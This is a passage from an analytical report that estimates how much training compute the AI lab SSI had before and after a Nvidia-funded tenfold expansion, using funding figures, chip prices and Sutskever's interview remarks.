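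Staff numbers are also uncertain. JNS reported about 20 employees in 2025, and Globes reported over 50 in August 2026. Counting LinkedIn profiles would probably undercount them, because SSI discourages employees from mentioning the company there. The uncertainty hardly affects the compute estimate, since a year's cash pay for 50 people would be about 1% of what SSI had raised before the Nvidia deal.

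### What $3 billion could have bought

Until July 2026 SSI had $3 billion, no revenue and no publicly known loans. The ceiling for that period uses the cheapest terms from the previous section, $0.70 per H100e-hour with 8-bit training at 50% utilisation:

- $3 billion ÷ $0.70 = 4.3 billion chip-hours
- 4.3 billion × 3,600 × 1,979e12 FLOP per second × 50% = 1.5e28 FLOP

This is about 30 times Grok 4's compute. Such a low price is more plausible for SSI than for most neolabs because SSI rented Google's chips, as Anthropic did. However, SSI was a much smaller customer than Anthropic.

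SSI can't have come close to this ceiling. Using 4.3 billion chip-hours in the 25 months before the Nvidia deal would have taken an average of 235,000 H100e, more than Epoch estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2024. SSI also couldn't have known that another $5 billion would arrive, so it had a reason not to spend everything.

Assuming a steadier budget gives a more useful upper estimate. If SSI had spent $1.5 billion a year at $2 per H100e-hour, it could have rented about 86,000 H100e. In 100 days, at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, those chips would deliver 2.9e26 FLOP, a little over half of Grok 4's compute.

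The guesses in the $1 billion worked example lower the estimate further because they allow for unspent money and experiments. Scaled to $3 billion, they give a largest training run of 1e26 FLOP, with a 90% interval of 2.4e25 to 4.4e26, if SSI was trying to train a large model at all.

If Alphabet received shares in return for Google's computing, the $3 billion may already include the value of that computing. There is no public evidence that Google gave SSI any additional computing, and the ceiling of 1.5e28 FLOP assumes that it didn't.

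### Working back from a tenfold expansion

The second method starts from the $5 billion. Suppose SSI uses it to rent chips for two to three years at $1.30 to $2.00 per H100e-hour:

- $5 billion ÷ (3 years × 8,760 hours × $2.00) = about 95,000 H100e
- $5 billion ÷ (2 years × 8,760 hours × $1.30) = about 220,000 H100e

If this is ten times what SSI had before, its old capacity was about 9,500 to 22,000 H100e. Again assuming 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, a 100-day run on all of its chips would reach 3e25 to 8e25 FLOP before the expansion and 3e26 to 8e26 FLOP after it.

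The calculation depends on these assumptions:

- Nvidia invested $5 billion in cash, and SSI can use all of it now.
- SSI spends the whole sum on chips, and no other money pays for them.
- Capacity stays constant for the two to three years.
- SSI's new total is exactly ten times the old one, counted in H100e.
- The largest run uses every chip for 100 days.

Training in 8-bit would double all four FLOP figures.

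The price range suits 2025 better than July 2026. The H100 contract price was $2.35 an hour in March 2026, and the B300 index was $2.90 in late November. At those prices, $5 billion rents only 66,000 to 121,000 H100e, which implies a capacity of 6,600 to 12,000 H100e before the expansion. The estimate for a 100-day run falls to 2e25 to 4e25 FLOP before the expansion and 2e26 to 4e26 FLOP after it.

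SSI and Nvidia haven't published a price for the Vera Rubin systems. In both August 2025 and autumn 2026, Blackwell chips cost about as much per H100e as the H100 did, so it is reasonable to assume that Vera Rubin does too. A multi-year contract, or a discount from a supplier that is also an investor, could bring SSI's price below $2.35. The estimate based on 2025 prices is therefore possible, though less likely.

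SSI might also buy the chips. The joint statement mentions only "access", and Sutskever spoke of "a big NVIDIA computer", which fits either buying or renting. Thezvi points out in *AI #190* that buying can be far cheaper than renting. Amazon's New Carlisle site cost $50,000 per H100e, including the buildings. At that price, $5 billion buys 100,000 H100e, which is well within the range from renting. SSI could buy more if someone else paid for the buildings.

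### If earlier cash also pays for the new chips

The weakest assumption is that Nvidia's money alone pays for the expansion. At the middle of Epoch's 2025 price range, $1.35 per H100e-hour, each H100e costs about $23,700 over two years. Even two full years of its old 6,600 to 12,000 H100e would have cost SSI only $155 million to $290 million. Unless it had large unreported expenses, SSI should have about $2.7 billion of its first $3 billion left. The estimate therefore implies that SSI has a large cash reserve but assumes it won't spend any of it on the new chips.

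Including that cash raises both capacities. Suppose all $8 billion goes on chips, past and future. For each H100e that SSI had before, it spent $23,700 over two years and now has to rent ten more:

- 10 × 8,760 hours × 2 years × $2.35 = about $412,000
- $412,000 + $23,700 = about $435,000
- $8 billion ÷ $435,000 = about 18,400 H100e before, and 184,000 after

Renting for three years at $2.90 instead gives 10,200 before and 102,000 after.

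| Money and price per H100e-hour | H100e before | H100e after | 100-day run before, FLOP | 100-day run after, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion at $1.30–2.00 | 9,500–22,000 | 95,000–220,000 | 3e25–8e25 | 3e26–8e26 |
| $5 billion at $2.35–2.90 | 6,600–12,000 | 66,000–121,000 | 2e25–4e25 | 2e26–4e26 |
| $8 billion, including past spending, at $2.35–2.90 | 10,000–18,000 | 102,000–184,000 | 3e25–6e25 | 3e26–6e26 |

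The last two rows together give a reasonable working range of about 7,000 to 18,000 H100e before the expansion and 66,000 to 184,000 after it. The true range is wider because some of the other assumptions could fail. If Nvidia is paying in stages, as it once planned to do with OpenAI, the new capacity will be lower for now. If "an order of magnitude" means six or fifteen times, the new capacity stays the same, but the earlier capacity could have been anywhere from 4,400 to 31,000 H100e.

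The tenfold claim is also evidence against the opposite possibility, that SSI had already spent nearly all of its $3 billion on chips. At $1.35 an hour, that money would have paid for about 127,000 H100e over two years. Ten times as many would cost $26 billion a year at $2.35 an hour, and Nvidia's $5 billion would run out in 70 days. SSI attributed the expansion to Nvidia's investment, so it probably started with far fewer than 127,000 H100e. This inference would fail if SSI were counting on another large funding round before July 2027.

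### Sutskever's argument about research compute

In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (not the SemiAnalysis analyst cited earlier) asked Sutskever how SSI could tell which of its ideas would work without the compute that other labs have. Sutskever replied that SSI's research compute was "really not that small". He said that its rivals had raised far more money, but that much of their compute goes to inference. They also need engineers and salespeople for their products, and some of their researchers work on product features. He argued that after subtracting all of this, "the difference becomes a lot smaller".

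The part about inference can be checked against figures from Epoch AI, which estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference. For Anthropic, it uses press reports of $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference that year. The table compares these budgets with the $1.5 billion a year that SSI could have spent if it had used up its $3 billion in two years. The 2024 row uses the research total that Epoch AI derived from OpenAI's reported spending.

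| Developer and year | All compute | Research and training | All compute, multiple of SSI's budget | Research and training, multiple of SSI's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | $5 billion | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | about $8 billion | 11 | 5 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $4.1 billion | 4.5 | 2.7 |

Sutskever was right that inference exaggerates the gap. Excluding inference halves OpenAI's lead in 2025 and cuts Anthropic's by 40%. But OpenAI could still spend about five times as much on research compute as SSI, even if SSI spent its money as fast as the table assumes.

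SSI probably spent much more slowly than that. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. Half of that, about 870,000, is roughly 50 to 130 times the old capacity implied by SSI's tenfold claim. So although subtracting inference narrows the gap in budgets, the gap in running chips was probably much wider than the two companies' funding suggests.

Patel raised a similar objection, saying that public estimates put OpenAI's spending on experiments at $5 billion to $6 billion a year, more than SSI's total funding. Sutskever answered that other labs divide their compute among many projects and kinds of data, so it "becomes fragmented". A lab that concentrates on one idea could then match a rival's largest run with a much smaller budget.

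SSI's old fleet looks too small for a training run the size of GPT-4.5's, even if every chip worked on one model. GPT-4.5 took an estimated 185 million chip-hours. In 100 days, SSI's 7,000 to 18,000 H100 equivalents would provide 17 million to 43 million, so its run would have been 4 to 11 times smaller.

Sutskever also argued that research doesn't need the largest computers. He said that no experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer used more than 64 GPUs, and estimated that two current GPUs could do the same work. He believed SSI had enough compute to convince itself and others that its ideas were right. Patel pointed out that the transformer became standard only after people had validated it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. His account fits SSI's announcement eight months later, when he said the company now had "research that is worthy of scaling up",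 which suggests that it hadn't yet scaled that research up much.

### The model that investors expected in August 2026

SSI originally said that it wouldn't release any product until it had built superintelligence, according to JNS. In November 2025, Patel asked Sutskever whether that was still the plan. He said "maybe", and gave two reasons for changing it: superintelligence might take a long time, and people benefit from seeing powerful AI in use. A release in 2026 would therefore not have contradicted SSI's recent statements.

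The August date came from Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides has invested in SSI. According to 机器之心, he said on a podcast in early August that SSI planned to release its first model that month. Globes repeated his claim on 26 August and gave early the following week as the deadline. The joint statement with Nvidia doesn't mention a model release, and Globes noted that Sutskever was silent.

Other clues were even less direct. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, an SSI investor, wrote that he had just got access to the most important model release of the year, but didn't name the model or its developer. Globes quoted a University of Toronto researcher who had tried an unnamed company's model and was impressed by how much it remembered about him. Commentators concluded that both posts were about SSI. That is plausible given Casado's link to the company, but nobody at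 SSI confirmed it.

Globes also reported speculation by outside experts that SSI had built a model that updates its weights, the numbers that determine its answers, as it processes text. If so, the model's training would continue after release, and an outsider estimating the scale of that training would have to decide when to stop counting.

As of December 2026, there is no known report that SSI has released a model. Singh's article of 22 October describes SSI as one of the most prominent neolabs and mentions Thinking Machines' product, Tinker, but no product from SSI. It would probably have mentioned an SSI model if one had come out in August or September. Baker's prediction therefore seems to have been wrong, though SSI may have shown a model privately to investors or postponed a release.

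We would have learned little about the expansion from a model released in August. SSI announced the Nvidia deal only five weeks before the end of that month, so it would have trained the model almost entirely on its old chips. The working range for those chips gives at most about 6e25 FLOP in 100 days at 16-bit precision, or 1.2e26 at 8-bit.

### Which hypotheses survive

The table sets out what different claims about SSI's largest run would require. All the chip numbers assume a 100-day run at 40% utilisation.

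| Claim | What it would take | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2026, a run above 1.5e28 FLOP | More money than SSI had | Excluded, unless a partner supplied chips cheaply or free |
| Before July 2026, a run of Grok 4's size (5e26) | 146,000 H100e in 16-bit | SSI could afford it, but the tenfold claim makes it very unlikely |
| Before July 2026, a run above the EU's 1e25 threshold | 2,900 H100e in 16-bit | Open |
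| Before July 2026, only small experiments | A few hundred chips or more | Open |
| By December 2026, a completed run of Grok 4's size on the new chips | 146,000 H100e by late August | Very unlikely |
| After the expansion, a run of Grok 4's size | 146,000 H100e in 16-bit or 73,000 in 8-bit | Open |
| After the expansion, a run at the tentative 2026 frontier (1e27) | 292,000 H100e in 16-bit or 146,000 in 8-bit | Open, but needs 8-bit training, a longer run or more money |

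If SSI had already had 146,000 H100e, a tenfold expansion would cost about $30 billion a year at $2.35 an hour, and its $8 billion would last about three months. SSI could have matched Grok 4 with fewer chips only by training for much longer. At the top of the working range, 18,000 H100e training in 8-bit for a year would reach about 4.5e26 FLOP. That would have left no chips for experiments, yet SSI describes its work in that period as advancing a new research direction.

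Timing makes a completed run on the new chips unlikely. To finish by early December, a 100-day run had to start by late August, about a month after the announcement. Vera Rubin reached full production only in July, according to Dina, and SSI gave itself until July 2027 to complete the expansion.

It is harder to judge whether SSI will use the new chips for one large model. Its statement that its research is ready to scale is better evidence than the size of the deal. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of labs preparing a large run would say this, as would 30% of labs planning more small experiments, perhaps to please investors. The chance of a large run then rises from the previous section's 20% to 40%.

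SSI's small staff supports the same conclusion. At 50 employees, its old capacity was about 130 to 370 H100e per employee, similar to the large developers' figures. The new capacity would be about 1,300 to 3,700 per employee, probably more than small experiments alone would use unless SSI hires many more people or relies heavily on coding agents.
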